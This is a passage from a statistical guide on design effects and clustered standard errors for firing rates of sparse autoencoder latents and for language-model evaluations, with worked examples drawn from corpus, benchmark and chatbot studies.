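Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, applied a test of this kind to ten blood measurements from 14,705 adults in an American health survey. The survey's sampling units formed 90 groups. For each measurement, Noonan marked people above a cutoff and compared ρ̂ with its values under 200 shuffles of the group labels. ρ̂ exceeded the 95th percentile of its shuffled values for all ten measurements when the cutoff was the 90th percentile, but for only five when it was the 99th. Correlation may be weaker among extreme values,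 but any correlation is also harder to detect at a higher cutoff because fewer people exceed it.

### How ρ changes with the threshold

Changing the threshold changes which tokens count as firings, and so how strongly the firings are correlated. Noonan studies this dependence in a preprint whose main result concerns cutoffs estimated from the data, such as a probe threshold set at the 90th percentile of observed scores. Another sample would give a different cutoff, with a different share of the population below it. Noonan proves that, with many independent clusters of equal size m, the variance of that share is the Bernoulli variance multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here ρ is the within-cluster correlation of whether scores fall above or below the cutoff, not of the scores themselves. For a fixed threshold such as zero, this is Kish's formula.

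The clearest data come from CoNLL-2003, a collection of text annotated with the names of people, places and organisations. Noonan scored 14,041 sentences from 946 documents by how poorly a name-finding model's predictions fitted the correct labels. Because the observations are sentences, the values of ρ don't apply to tokens, but a threshold acts the same way on both. The documents contain 3 to 197 sentences, with a mean of 14.8 and a size-biased mean of 26.4.

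To check the estimates, Noonan drew 4,000 samples at each cutoff, each made up of whole documents totaling about 1,000 sentences. The variation between these samples gives a measured effective sample size.

| Cutoff percentile | ρ̂ | Design effect | Predicted effective size | Measured effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.135 | 4.42 | 217 | 217 |
| 80th | 0.083 | 3.09 | 311 | 326 |
| 90th | 0.037 | 1.95 | 497 | 485 |
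| 95th | 0.027 | 1.69 | 575 | 621 |

The effective sample size of the same sentences is almost three times as large at the 95th percentile cutoff as at the median. In a control that drew sentences individually, it stayed near 1,000 at every cutoff. All four intraclass correlations also exceeded those obtained with shuffled document labels, by a factor of 34 at the median and 6.3 at the 95th percentile.

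The table's estimates of ρ come from a formula based on counts:

design effect = [k/(k − 1)] × Σ(xᵢ − mᵢp̂)²/[N p̂(1 − p̂)]

Subtracting one from the design effect and dividing the result by the size-biased mean length minus one gives ρ̂. The analysis-of-variance estimator gave higher values, 0.063 at the 90th percentile and 0.050 at the 95th. These would predict effective sample sizes of 372 and 428, 23% and 31% below the measured ones.

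The two estimators disagree because they weight documents differently. The count formula squares the gap between a document's count and its expected count. The analysis of variance divides the same square by the document's length. If a 100-sentence document and a 10-sentence document have the same rate, the long one gets 100 times the weight in the count formula but only 10 times in the analysis of variance. This makes little difference if ρ is the same in every document. If correlation is weaker in long documents, the analysis of variance gives a higher ρ̂, which would fit the pattern here. The variance of a pooled rate depends on the counts, so the count formula has the appropriate weights for a design effect. It can also provide a standard error without a separate estimate of ρ.

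ρ need not fall as the threshold rises. For normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.6, Noonan calculates a correlation between exceedances of 0.32 at the 90th percentile and 0.18 at the 99th. But if two scores are identical with probability q and otherwise independent, the correlation is q at every threshold. A latent that responds strongly to an entire document, such as one for Arabic script, could remain highly correlated at thresholds well above zero.

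A researcher also cannot calculate ρ from the raw activation values and apply it to firings. Noonan scored 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs by how confidently a model judged each question unanswerable. The raw scores of questions on the same paragraph had an estimated correlation of −0.003. After Noonan applied a cutoff at the 90th percentile, the estimate was 0.064, well above 0.007, the 95th percentile of estimates from shuffled data.

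### Corpora and pooled groups

ρ also depends on the mixture of texts. Suppose 1% of the documents in a corpus are in Arabic, and a latent fires independently on 60% of the tokens in those documents and never elsewhere. In the whole corpus, ρ is about 0.60, because one firing reveals that the document is in Arabic. In the Arabic documents alone, ρ is zero. The latent, model and threshold are the same in both cases.

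Even when a corpus changes only how often a latent fires, ρ can change. Write CV for the coefficient of variation of the sequences' underlying firing rates. Under the beta-binomial model,

ρ = CV² × p/(1 − p)

Two latents whose firing rates vary by the same proportion between sequences can have very different values of ρ if one fires more often. Medical statisticians have the same problem with binary outcomes, as Crespi, Wong and Wu (2011) discuss in *A new dependence parameter approach to improve the design*. For that reason, *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* recommends estimating ρ separately in each arm of a trial.

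Interpretability studies often use fixed numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, which are similar to the arms of a trial. Suppose half of the prompts are harmful, a latent fires on 30% of tokens in harmful prompts and 10% in harmless ones, and tokens are independent within each prompt. Within each group, ρ is zero. If a researcher pools the groups, the 20-point difference between them appears as correlation within prompts, and ρ is 0.0625. For 500-token prompts, that gives a design effect of about 32. But the difference between groups adds nothing to the variance of the pooled rate, because every new sample would contain equal numbers of both kinds of prompt. The true design effect is 0.94.

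The pooled value would be correct if the researcher had drawn prompts at random from a population that was half harmful, because the proportion of harmful prompts would then vary from sample to sample. For a comparison between the groups, ρ should be estimated within each group, however the prompts were selected.

Zhang and Martinez avoided this error when they measured the correlation between repeated judgments by language models. The models judged whether a response agreed with a reference answer. A good judge accepts most correct responses and rejects most incorrect ones, so pooling the two kinds of response would make its judgments look highly correlated simply because it was accurate. Zhang and Martinez therefore calculated the design effect separately for correct and incorrect responses. In the pooled data, the two models that reason by default seemed to have much higher correlations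 than the others, but that difference disappeared once the groups were separated.

Separating the groups is harder if nobody has labelled them. Zhang and Martinez also fitted a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions to infer the groups from the counts alone. In simulations with 250 items and ten judgments each, its 95% intervals for the judge's total error rate contained the true value 95% of the time at ρ = 0.25, but only 36% at ρ = 0.90. When correlation is that strong, almost every item has either no positive judgments or ten, and the counts give little indication of whether there are two kinds of item or one kind with strongly correlated judgments.

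## How strongly tokens in a sequence depend on one another

Once a word has appeared in a document, it is much more likely than usual to appear there again, which linguists call burstiness. A sparse autoencoder latent that responds to one word is therefore bursty too. A latent that responds to a subject or a tone of voice may stay active for much longer.

### Words come in bursts

Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, asked how likely a news story that mentions the name Noriega is to mention it again. If a fraction p of stories mention the name and repeat mentions are independent, about p² should mention it twice. Church found that the fraction was closer to p/2. For a name that appears in 1% of stories, that is one story in 200 rather than one in 10,000. Church also split documents in half and checked whether words in the first half reappeared in the second. Names and technical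 terms repeated more strongly than function words, and a word's overall frequency made surprisingly little difference.

The p/2 rule gives a rough design effect for a latent that fires only on one name. Suppose the name appears in 1% of 500-token stories, and each mention has an even chance of being followed by another in the same story. Stories containing the name then have two mentions on average, but the story containing a randomly chosen mention has three on average. The approximation for rare latents therefore gives a design effect of about 3, even though the corresponding ρ is only 0.004.

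In *How Random Is a Corpus?*, Evert (2006) traces the problem to how linguists collect text. He compares a corpus to books taken from a library. Even if the linguist chooses the books at random, counting every word in them does not give a random sample of words.

In *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016) examined how dependence between words affects comparisons between two bodies of text. They ran a controlled resampling experiment and then compared fiction by men and women in the British National Corpus. Tests that treat all words as independent, such as chi-squared, could overstate the significance of a difference, especially for words concentrated in a few texts. The researchers recommend tests that treat each text as one observation.

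### Correlation between activations

Latents are computed from a model's activations rather than from the words themselves, and the activations at one token also carry information about the text before it. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in two pretrained models run on samples from the Pile. They found that a weighted sum of the activations at 500 earlier tokens could reproduce up to 80% of the variance in the activations at one token.

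That figure is not an intraclass correlation, because the calculation chooses new weights for every token, whereas ρ compares the same latent at two tokens. Some of the figure would also arise by chance. In a model such as Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, a weighted sum of 500 unrelated vectors would account for about 22% of the variance of a random one. The preceding text clearly has a strong influence on the activations as a whole, but an individual latent could still fire almost independently from one token to the next.

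Lubana and colleagues also found that the correlation between tokens a given distance apart depends on where they are in the sequence. For comparison, they built an artificial stationary signal, one whose statistical properties do not change with position, and its correlations stayed nearly constant. The number of independent quantities needed to describe the activations also grew as the sequence went on.

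The design effect formula still works in these conditions, but a value of ρ estimated from the first 128 tokens of each document may be wrong for later tokens, even at the same distances between tokens. A firing rate that changes with position matters much less. For example, if a latent never fires in the first half of a 500-token sequence and fires independently on 4% of tokens in the second half, the design effect is 0.98.

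Lubana and colleagues show that the standard training objective for sparse autoencoders implicitly assumes that latents are independent across tokens, because it adds up a separate penalty for each token. The trained latents need not satisfy this assumption, so the objective does not justify using the Bernoulli formula.

The assumption may nevertheless make latents less persistent than the activations they come from. Lubana and colleagues split the activations across a story into slowly and quickly changing parts, and compared both with the latents of three standard autoencoders. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the latents scored 0.54 for the quick part and between 0.35 and 0.37 for the slow part. When the researchers grouped a story's tokens by their latents, the groups mostly reflected the tokens' words rather than the events they belonged to.

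A limit on how many latents can be active at once may have a similar effect. If a passage requires more dimensions than the limit allows, similar activations can trigger different latents. Different latents might then represent a page-long subject at different tokens, each with a lower ρ than a single latent for the whole subject would have.

### Latents trained to persist

Some autoencoders are trained to make latents persist across tokens. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) assumed that meaning tends to last through a passage while grammar changes from word to word. They designated a fifth of about 16,000 latents as high-level and the rest as low-level, then added a training term that encourages the high-level latents to have similar values at adjacent tokens.

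They then measured how smoothly latents change across tokens. For each latent that fires in a sequence, they took the largest change in its activation between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the model's activations. They averaged this over latents and sequences, so a lower score means smoother latents.

| Autoencoder | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal, high-level latents | 0.09 | 0.10 |
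| Matryoshka | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| BatchTopK | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The Matryoshka and BatchTopK autoencoders are baselines whose training doesn't reward persistence. The high-level latents are smoother than both, as they were trained to be, but the score can't be converted into ρ because it measures only the steepest change. A latent that jumps from 0 to 1 for a single token can have the same score as one that jumps to 1 and stays there for 250 tokens, although the second's firings are far more correlated.

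A variation on the experiment shows the difference between smoothness and dependence over longer distances. During training, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier token fewer than 25 positions back, instead of the one immediately before it. The smoothness score did not change, but small classifiers using five latents identified which exam question a token came from more accurately, by 0.11. The latents therefore differed more between sequences, even though their steps between adjacent tokens were no smaller on average. Differences between sequences make the design effect grow with length.

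Bhalla and colleagues also joined four unrelated texts into one sequence, including a letter by Charles Darwin and an article about *Animal Farm*. The most active high-level latents mostly switched on and off at the boundaries between texts. But some kept firing in later texts that seemed unrelated to them. Tokens from different documents may therefore be correlated when researchers pack those documents into one context.

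### Neighbouring chunks and shuffled chunks

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a comparison closer to ρ in *Beyond Token Scale*. They trained autoencoders on the average activations of chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. To measure persistence, they took 2,048 pairs of adjacent chunks from the same document and counted how often a latent was active in both. They then repeated the count after shuffling the chunks across documents while keeping their lengths matched. The difference between the two rates is the persistence lift.

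The subtraction removes coincidences that would occur even if documents did not matter. For chunks of one length, write q for the fraction in which the latent is active and ρ_c for the correlation between neighbours. Then

lift = [q² + ρ_c q(1 − q)] − q² = ρ_c q(1 − q)

Dividing by q(1 − q) gives the correlation. The same method works for tokens. A researcher can measure how often a latent fires at both of two random tokens from one sequence, subtract how often it fires at both of two random tokens from different sequences, and divide the result by p(1 − p).

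Wang and colleagues average the lift over latents without this division, so common latents dominate the average. A latent active in half of all chunks can have a lift of up to 0.25, but one active in 1% of chunks can't exceed 0.01. The autoencoder they trained to predict each chunk's neighbour unsurprisingly had the highest average lift, but its latents don't necessarily have the highest correlations.

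The chunk-level measurement differs from token-level ρ in two more ways. For an autoencoder that reads single tokens, a latent counts as active in a chunk if it fires anywhere in it, so one firing in a 512-token chunk counts as much as 500. The model also processed the chunks separately, so any dependence between them came from the text. In an ordinary long context, the model can carry information from the first chunk to the second, which could add more dependence.

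Wang and colleagues' retrieval test is a better indication of how much latents differ between documents. The task was to match one chunk to another from the same document among 749 chunks of equal length. The two matching chunks shared few words. The best autoencoder that reads single tokens, a temporal one, ranked the correct chunk in its top five 64.1% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random guessing. The autoencoder trained to predict neighbours reached 77.0%.

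Token-level latents can therefore contain a lot of information about which document a token came from, even when repeated words offer little help. This does not imply that any one latent has a high ρ, because the comparison combines 65,536 latents, and many weak differences between documents could together identify the right document.

### Token entropy

Some quantities measured at each token are not strongly correlated with their values at neighbouring tokens. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) studies token entropy, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and higher when many are plausible.

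Ten models answered questions from eight datasets, with a limit of 128 or 256 tokens per answer. The researchers calculated the correlation between the entropies of adjacent tokens in each of 18,705 answers and found a median of 0.061. They then applied the formula for correlation that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. An answer with the median correlation has an effective sample size of about 0.89 times its nominal size, so a naive standard error for its mean entropy would be only about 6% too small.

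This is useful evidence that dependence between neighbouring tokens can be weak, though the ratio of 0.89 may be slightly too high. The median correlation at a distance of two tokens was about 0.03, whereas the formula assumes 0.004. If correlation started at 0.061 and halved at each step, the ratio would be 0.80. Estimates of autocorrelation also tend to be too low in short sequences.

Short answers also make the spread of the estimates hard to interpret. Villani and colleagues found correlations within the range expected from independent values in 80.5% of answers. For a 30-token answer, that range extends to 0.36 in either direction, so it would include some substantial correlations. They also found correlations stronger than 0.3, positive or negative, in 15.8% of answers, but about a tenth of 30-token answers would exceed that threshold by chance.

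The larger limitation is that the calculation probably leaves out differences between answers. The appendix that reports it does not give the autocorrelation formula, but the usual method first subtracts each sequence's mean. If one answer has high entropy throughout and another has low entropy throughout, the subtraction removes that difference.

Suppose entropy averages 1 in half of the answers and 3 in the other half, and varies independently from token to token around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. The true autocorrelation within every answer is zero, but half of the total variance lies between answers, so ρ is 0.5. With 128 tokens per answer, the design effect is 64.5.

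The 0.89 therefore applies to the mean entropy of one particular answer, not to a mean over many answers that is meant to describe the model's answers in general. A mean of the second kind requires measuring correlation around the population mean. If that correlation were 0.061 for every pair of tokens in 500-token sequences, the design effect would be about 31 instead of 1.13.

The same study contains evidence that answers differ in their average entropy. Villani and colleagues wanted to detect hallucinations, which are answers containing false information. Across the 80 combinations of model and dataset, the median probability that a hallucinated answer had a higher mean entropy than a faithful one was 0.652, compared with 0.5 for guessing. That could not happen if all tokens in all answers were independent draws from one distribution. We can't infer the size of ρ from this result, but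 it means that the correlation within answers is only part of the dependence.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, requires independent observations. Villani and colleagues also argue that serial dependence does not affect the false-positive rate of their test because it is distribution-free, but "distribution-free" means only that the test works for distributions of any continuous shape.

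### Which latents should have a high ρ

None of these measurements is an intraclass correlation for an individual latent, so a ranking of latents by ρ has to be partly inferred. If a latent fires on a fraction q of the tokens in relevant sequences and never elsewhere, as in the earlier example of Arabic documents, then

ρ = (q − p)/(1 − p)

where p is the overall firing rate. For a rare latent, ρ is approximately q. What matters is how densely the latent fires once its subject has come up.

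The table applies this reasoning to 500-token sequences. Its values are calculated from behaviours assumed for illustration.

| Latent responds to | Assumed behaviour | ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common word or punctuation mark | Fires on 5% of tokens; the rate has a coefficient of variation of 0.2 between sequences | 0.002 | 2.1 |
| A rare name | Appears in 1% of sequences, with an even chance of another mention after each one | 0.004 | 3.0 |
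| A topic | Fires on 10% of tokens in 1% of sequences | 0.10 | 50 |
| A persona | Fires on every assistant token, half of the text, in 2% of conversations | 0.49 | 247 |

The low values for single words are consistent with Church's finding that function words repeat less than names. Even these low values at least double the variance.

Syntactic latents should also have a low ρ when they respond to something that most texts contain at similar rates, such as the start of a sentence. They may even fire more evenly than they would by chance, since two sentences can't start at adjacent tokens. But some syntactic patterns are much more common in one kind of text than in another. A latent for indentation in code would fire often in programs and hardly at all in novels, so its ρ should be closer to that of a topical latent.

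The evidence that topical latents persist comes mainly from autoencoders designed to encourage persistence. In an ordinary autoencoder, topical latents may be a minority. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents from a BatchTopK autoencoder and had a language model judge ten strong activations of each, taken from different documents. It judged that only 17.2% represented a stable concept that a surface pattern could not explain. If the judge was right, most latents respond to words, formatting or nothing consistent, and many of them may have a low ρ. However, a researcher studying deception or medical advice is likely to choose latents that do represent a stable concept.

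The table's high value for persona-like latents, which respond to a character, role or style that a model adopts, is entirely inferred. It also depends on the persona appearing in only some conversations. Suppose another latent fires on every assistant token in all conversations, and the assistant always writes exactly half of the text. This latent looks identical to a persona-like latent within an assistant turn, but it fires the same number of times in every conversation, so its ρ is at the lower bound of −0.002.

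## Datasets analysed with and without clustering

Several researchers have calculated the uncertainty of a result twice, once treating their observations as independent and once allowing for clusters. Most of these comparisons concern language models' answers, not their activations. The clusters are small, such as a few questions about one passage or twenty answers to one prompt. Their values of ρ can't be used as estimates for latents, but the comparisons show how much allowing for clusters can change an error bar.

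### Questions about the same passage

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM includes each school mathematics problem in several languages. The clusters are therefore passages in DROP and RACE-H, and problems with all their translations in MGSM. The clustered standard error assumes independence only between clusters.

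| Benchmark | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Design effect | Questions per cluster | Rough ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 16.4 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 10 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.09 |

The last three columns are calculated from Miller's figures. The design effect is the square of the ratio, and ρ is the design effect minus one, divided by the cluster size minus one. These values of ρ are rough because the cluster sizes come from a table that Miller labels as fictional. They also use the ordinary mean cluster size. If the number of questions per DROP passage had a coefficient of variation of 0.5, ρ for DROP would be about 0.43.

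On DROP, 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,030 independent ones, and accounting for clustering widens the 95% interval from ±0.9 points to ±2.6. The RACE-H interval changes little, partly because its clusters are small. If RACE-H had as many questions per passage as DROP, its ρ would give a design effect of about 2.4.

The MGSM result is lower than one might expect for ten versions of the same problem, which shows that observations can share nearly all their content and still be far from duplicates. The naive standard error implies that the model answered about 75% of questions correctly, assuming it got more than half right. At that accuracy and with ρ at 0.28, a model that solves a problem in one language solves it in another about 82% of the time.

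Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension benchmarks are probably too narrow. Meta also wrongly applied the Bernoulli formula to scores that allow partial credit. Such scores vary less than zeros and ones with the same mean, so this error widens the intervals. It can't affect a firing rate, because a latent either fires at a token or doesn't.

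### Repeated answers to one prompt

In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) measured how often chatbots with web search recommend a particular person when asked for, say, an estate agent in Warsaw. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, giving 2,400 answers, of which 25.8% named an individual. The ρ within prompts was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the effective sample size was 407.

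Żatuchin nevertheless reports the headline interval without this correction, as 24.1% to 27.6%, which is the interval for 2,400 independent answers. Using the effective size of 407 in the same formula gives 21.8% to 30.3%.

Accounting for clustering changed a comparison between languages more. Nine of the English prompts had exact translations into Lithuanian or Estonian. The models named somebody in 66 of 180 answers to the English prompts and 28 of 180 answers to the translations. A test that treated all 360 answers as independent gave p = 0.0000073. Żatuchin estimated a design effect of 6.49. Dividing the usual chi-squared statistic, 20.8, by 6.49 gives 3.2 and raises p to 0.074. A permutation test on the nine pairs gave p = 0.095. Żatuchin, whose company sells measurements of this kind, considers the direction of the effect clear but the test inconclusive.

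The models named an individual in 35.4% of answers about estate agents and 9.1% of answers about insurance brokers. This larger difference remained statistically significant after correction for a design effect of 5.41 (p = 5.8 × 10⁻⁸).

The design effect also varied between markets with almost the same rate. The models named somebody in 31.3% of answers to prompts about Poland and 32.3% of answers to prompts about the Baltic states, but the design effects were 2.31 and 8.86 respectively. With twenty answers per prompt, those correspond to ρ values of about 0.07 and 0.41. Similarly, a latent could fire equally often in two corpora but need very different corrections for clustering.

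Pooling groups inflates ρ in Żatuchin's data too. For the comparison between English and Lithuanian prompts about Vilnius, the design effect was 3.83 when estimated within each language and 5.35 when estimated from both together. Using the higher figure would make the standard error 18% too large.

Comparisons between models need different treatment because every model answered every prompt. A prompt that makes all four models likely to name somebody raises all four rates, so its effect largely cancels when we subtract one rate from another. Applying the design effect of 5.90 here would increase the standard error, when sharing prompts should reduce it. Żatuchin instead shuffled the outcomes within each prompt and found that the differences between models, whose rates ranged from 9.3% for Gemini to 38.0% for Grok, were far too large to be due to chance.

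For benchmarks, Miller similarly recommends taking the difference between two models' scores on each question. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half. Researchers can do the same when they compare the firing rates of two latents on the same sequences.

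Żatuchin also compared the sources cited in answers that did and did not name somebody. The share of citations from websites run by one individual professional was 2.6 percentage points higher in answers that named somebody, with an interval of 1.4 to 3.9 from resampling whole prompts. Resampling individual answers would make such intervals about a third too narrow, which implies a design effect of about 2.25. This is much smaller than the 5.90 for the naming rate in the same 2,400 answers, because the same prompt can produce answers of both kinds, so some of the variation between prompts cancels in the comparison.

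A statistical model that accounts for prompts can still produce too narrow an interval. Żatuchin fitted a logistic regression with a separate random term for each prompt. The estimated odds of naming somebody were 1.29 times as high in Poland as in the Baltics, with an interval of 1.06 to 1.57. But the estimated standard deviation between prompts was 1.30 on the log-odds scale, and the comparison involved only 30 Polish and 39 Baltic prompts. Variation between prompts alone gives a standard error of at least 1.30 × √(1/30 + 1/39), or 0.32, so the interval should run from about 0.7 to 2.4 or wider. Żatuchin used a variational approximation, a fast fitting method that can understate uncertainty. The separate comparison that corrected for the design effect found no significant difference between the two markets.

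### How often the naive interval is wrong

Anglin simulated a text classifier because the true accuracy is unknown in real data, so we can't check whether an interval contains it. The simulated classifier was right 90% of the time on average but was more accurate for some people's writing than others'. The correlation between two texts by the same person was about 0.11. With about 30 texts per person and between 5 and 50 people in the sample, intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time.

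The design effect predicts this figure. A naive 95% interval extends 1.96 naive standard errors either side of the estimate, which is 1.96/√(design effect) true standard errors. Anglin's texts have a design effect of about 4.3, so the interval extends about 0.94 true standard errors. A normally distributed estimate falls within that distance of its mean 65% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for the other examples, assuming enough clusters for the estimate to be roughly normal.

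| Data | Design effect | Expected coverage of a naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RACE-H questions | 1.2 | 93% |
| Anglin's simulation, about 3 texts per person | 1.3 | 92% |
| MGSM questions | 3.5 | 70% |
| Anglin's simulation, about 30 texts per person | 4.3 | 65% |
| Żatuchin's answers | 5.9 | 58% |
| DROP questions | 9.3 | 48% |
| 500-token conversations with ρ = 0.05 | 26 | 30% |

Replacing the number of texts with the effective sample size recovered most of the lost coverage. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, coverage reached 93.0%. Anglin then replaced the normal distribution with a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, because a variance estimated from only 20 people is imprecise, and coverage rose to 94.7%. This second adjustment matters for an experiment with a few dozen prompts but has almost no effect with thousands of sequences.

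Anglin's appendix includes a case where the naive interval worked. Anglin drew 1,200 texts directly from the whole population instead of choosing people and then taking several texts from each. Coverage was about 95% without correction for a range of values of ρ. Few people contributed many texts, so this was not a demanding test, but theory supports the result. When a researcher draws each text separately, one draw does not influence the next, even if both texts have the same author. The Bernoulli formula is likewise appropriate for single token positions drawn at random from an entire corpus, provided that the claim is only about that corpus.

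### When clustering changes little

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested whether loaded wording shifts the political opinions that language models express. They covered ten topics in up to three countries each, for a total of 23 topic-country combinations. For each combination, they compared answers to prompts favouring one side with answers to prompts favouring the other. Ten models, two kinds of wording and two answer formats gave 40 comparisons. All 40 were statistically significant when the researchers treated the 23 combinations as independent, and 38 remained significant when they clustered the combinations by topic.

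The two shifts that lost significance with clustering were 0.37 and 0.34 on a five-point scale. Their p-values rose from 0.017 to 0.102 and from 0.022 to 0.164. A shift of 0.16 remained significant. It was smaller but much more consistent across topics and countries, at 3.8 naive standard errors from zero, compared with about 2.5 for the other two.

So many effects remained significant because the clusters were small. Six topics appeared in all three countries, one in two and three in only one, so the size-biased mean cluster size is 2.65. Even if a topic produced the same shift in every country, we would expect the standard error to grow by a factor of only √2.65, or about 1.6. The 0.16 shift would still be 2.3 standard errors from zero, just above the 2.26 required with ten topics. With a design effect of 26, an effect must be about 10 naive standard errors from zero to remain significant.

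Averaging had also removed much of the dependence before the naive test. For each side of each combination, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues averaged 25 responses, from five prompts run five times each. They then analysed the 23 differences rather than more than a thousand separate responses. The equivalent for tokens is to calculate one rate per sequence before running any test.

A second experiment in the study, with a nominal sample size closer to that of a token study, had models answer survey questions after reading a short description of an invented user. The 2,700 descriptions and 116 questions provide up to 313,200 answers per model. Several apparent effects of the user's race and age lost significance when the researchers clustered the answers by question and description. These effects were already small, as no attribute except the user's stated ideology accounted for more than 1.9%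 of the variance left unexplained by the other predictors.

### A document check with too few samples

In *Formula-One Prompting*, Nitarach, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul (2026) counted phrases in text used to train language models and found that equations were much more common than code or step-by-step explanations. To check whether a few documents were responsible, they sampled 100 occurrences of each phrase and counted how many different documents these came from. For nearly every phrase, the sample came from about 100 documents, so they inferred roughly one occurrence per document.

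That inference is unsafe because 100 occurrences are too few to show whether a common phrase repeats within documents. The LaTeX command that opens a numbered equation occurs about 451,000 times in the corpus. If every document that contains it has ten occurrences, each of the 4,950 pairs among 100 random occurrences has a chance of about one in 50,000 of coming from the same document. There is therefore a 90% chance that all 100 come from different documents. In that case, the method would estimate one occurrence per document instead of ten.

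The results for a similar command, which opens a set of aligned equations, may even suggest that repetition within documents is common. The command occurs about 467,000 times, and the reported totals imply that two of the 100 sampled occurrences came from the same document. One match among the 4,950 possible pairs would be typical if an average occurrence shared its document with about 94 others. A single match could easily be due to chance, but it is not evidence that repetition is rare.

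The only two phrases with clear repetition were also very rare in the corpus. One occurred 71 times, averaging 8.88 per document, and the other occurred 886 times, an estimated 1.67 per document. These were the cases in which a sample of 100 could detect repetition. Nitarach and colleagues warn that one document full of equations may contain the command for a fraction ten or more times. Equations may still be more common than code however they are counted, but the check does not show that the occurrences are spread evenly across documents.

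The same mistake is easy to make with latents. If a researcher samples 100 of a latent's several million firings and each comes from a different sequence, the latent could still fire many times in each sequence. Counting all the firings in each sampled sequence would show whether it does.

### Neurons, mice and tokens

Neuroscientists often face the same problem. Moen, Fricano-Kugler and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Clustered Data*, describe experiments that measure several neurons in each mouse, which provides more observations without more mice. Neurons from the same mouse are correlated, like tokens from the same sequence.

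Ignoring this structure can also hide real effects. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* reports simulations of nested neuroscience experiments in which the wrong statistical model either increased false positives or made real effects harder to detect. When each animal provides measurements under both conditions, differences between animals cancel out of the comparison, as differences between prompts did in Żatuchin's comparison of models. An analysis that leaves those differences in the error term makes the error bar too wide, which can reduce power.

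McNabb and Murayama (2021) point out in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* that when every cluster has the same number of observations, averaging within clusters and running an ordinary test on the averages is mathematically equivalent to fitting a multilevel model. For equal-length prompts, a researcher can therefore simply calculate the firing rate in each prompt and treat those rates as the data. The standard error is the standard deviation of the rates divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

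The main difference in scale is the number of observations per cluster. If a researcher measures 20 neurons in each mouse and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. In a 500-token sequence, a ρ of only 0.008 gives about the same design effect.

Tokens also come in an order, unlike five answers by one model to the same prompt, so a ρ measured on repeated answers does not show how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance.

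Token studies usually contain far more clusters than Żatuchin's matched comparison, which had nine prompts per language, or the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, which had ten topics. A sample of 30,000 prompts allows a much more precise estimate of the variation between clusters, unless the latent fires in only a few of them. Żatuchin's results include a similar case. The models named an individual in 11.4% of 140 answers about insurance in Ireland, but they named only two people, one in 15 answers and the other in 5.

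## Clustered standard errors and resampling whole sequences

A clustered standard error is calculated directly from the differences between sequences. It requires no estimate of ρ and no assumption about how correlation fades with distance, as long as the sequences are independent of one another and fairly numerous.

### The formula, worked on five sequences

For each sequence i, the researcher stores the number of firings xᵢ and the number of tokens mᵢ. With k sequences and N tokens in total, the pooled rate is

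p̂ = Σxᵢ/Σmᵢ

Statisticians call this a ratio estimate, because a new sample would change both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The next step is to calculate how far each sequence's firings exceed or fall short of the number expected at the pooled rate:

eᵢ = xᵢ − p̂mᵢ

This is the sequence's residual total. The clustered standard error is

SE = √[k/(k − 1) × Σeᵢ²]/N

Suppose a latent fires 40 times in five sequences with 2,000 tokens between them, a rate of 2%.

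| Sequence | Tokens | Firings | Expected at 2% | Residual total | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 200 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 300 | 1 | 6 | −5 | 25 |
| 4 | 400 | 3 | 8 | −5 | 25 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 24 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 2,000 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 134 |

Multiplying 134 by 5/4, taking the square root and dividing by 2,000 gives a standard error of 0.65 percentage points, compared with 0.31 from the Bernoulli formula. The design effect is therefore 4.3, so the 2,000 tokens give about as much precision as 470 independent ones.

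The formula works because the error in the pooled rate is a sum of one term per sequence. If p is the true rate, then p̂ − p equals Σ(xᵢ − pmᵢ)/N. Each term averages zero over randomly drawn sequences, and the terms are independent, so their variances add. The squared residual totals estimate those variances. Because p̂ comes from the same sequences, the residuals are slightly too small on average, and the factor k/(k − 1) compensates for this.

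Miller writes the clustered standard error as a sum over every pair of observations in a cluster, which would mean 249,500 products for one 500-token conversation. Squaring the residual total gives the same sum in one step. (Miller's version leaves out k/(k − 1), which matters only when there are few clusters.) It isn't even necessary to keep the individual counts, since

Σeᵢ² = Σxᵢ² − 2p̂Σxᵢmᵢ + p̂²Σmᵢ²

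A program can update these sums as it reads each sequence, but the counts for each sequence are worth saving because they take up little space and most of the methods below need them.

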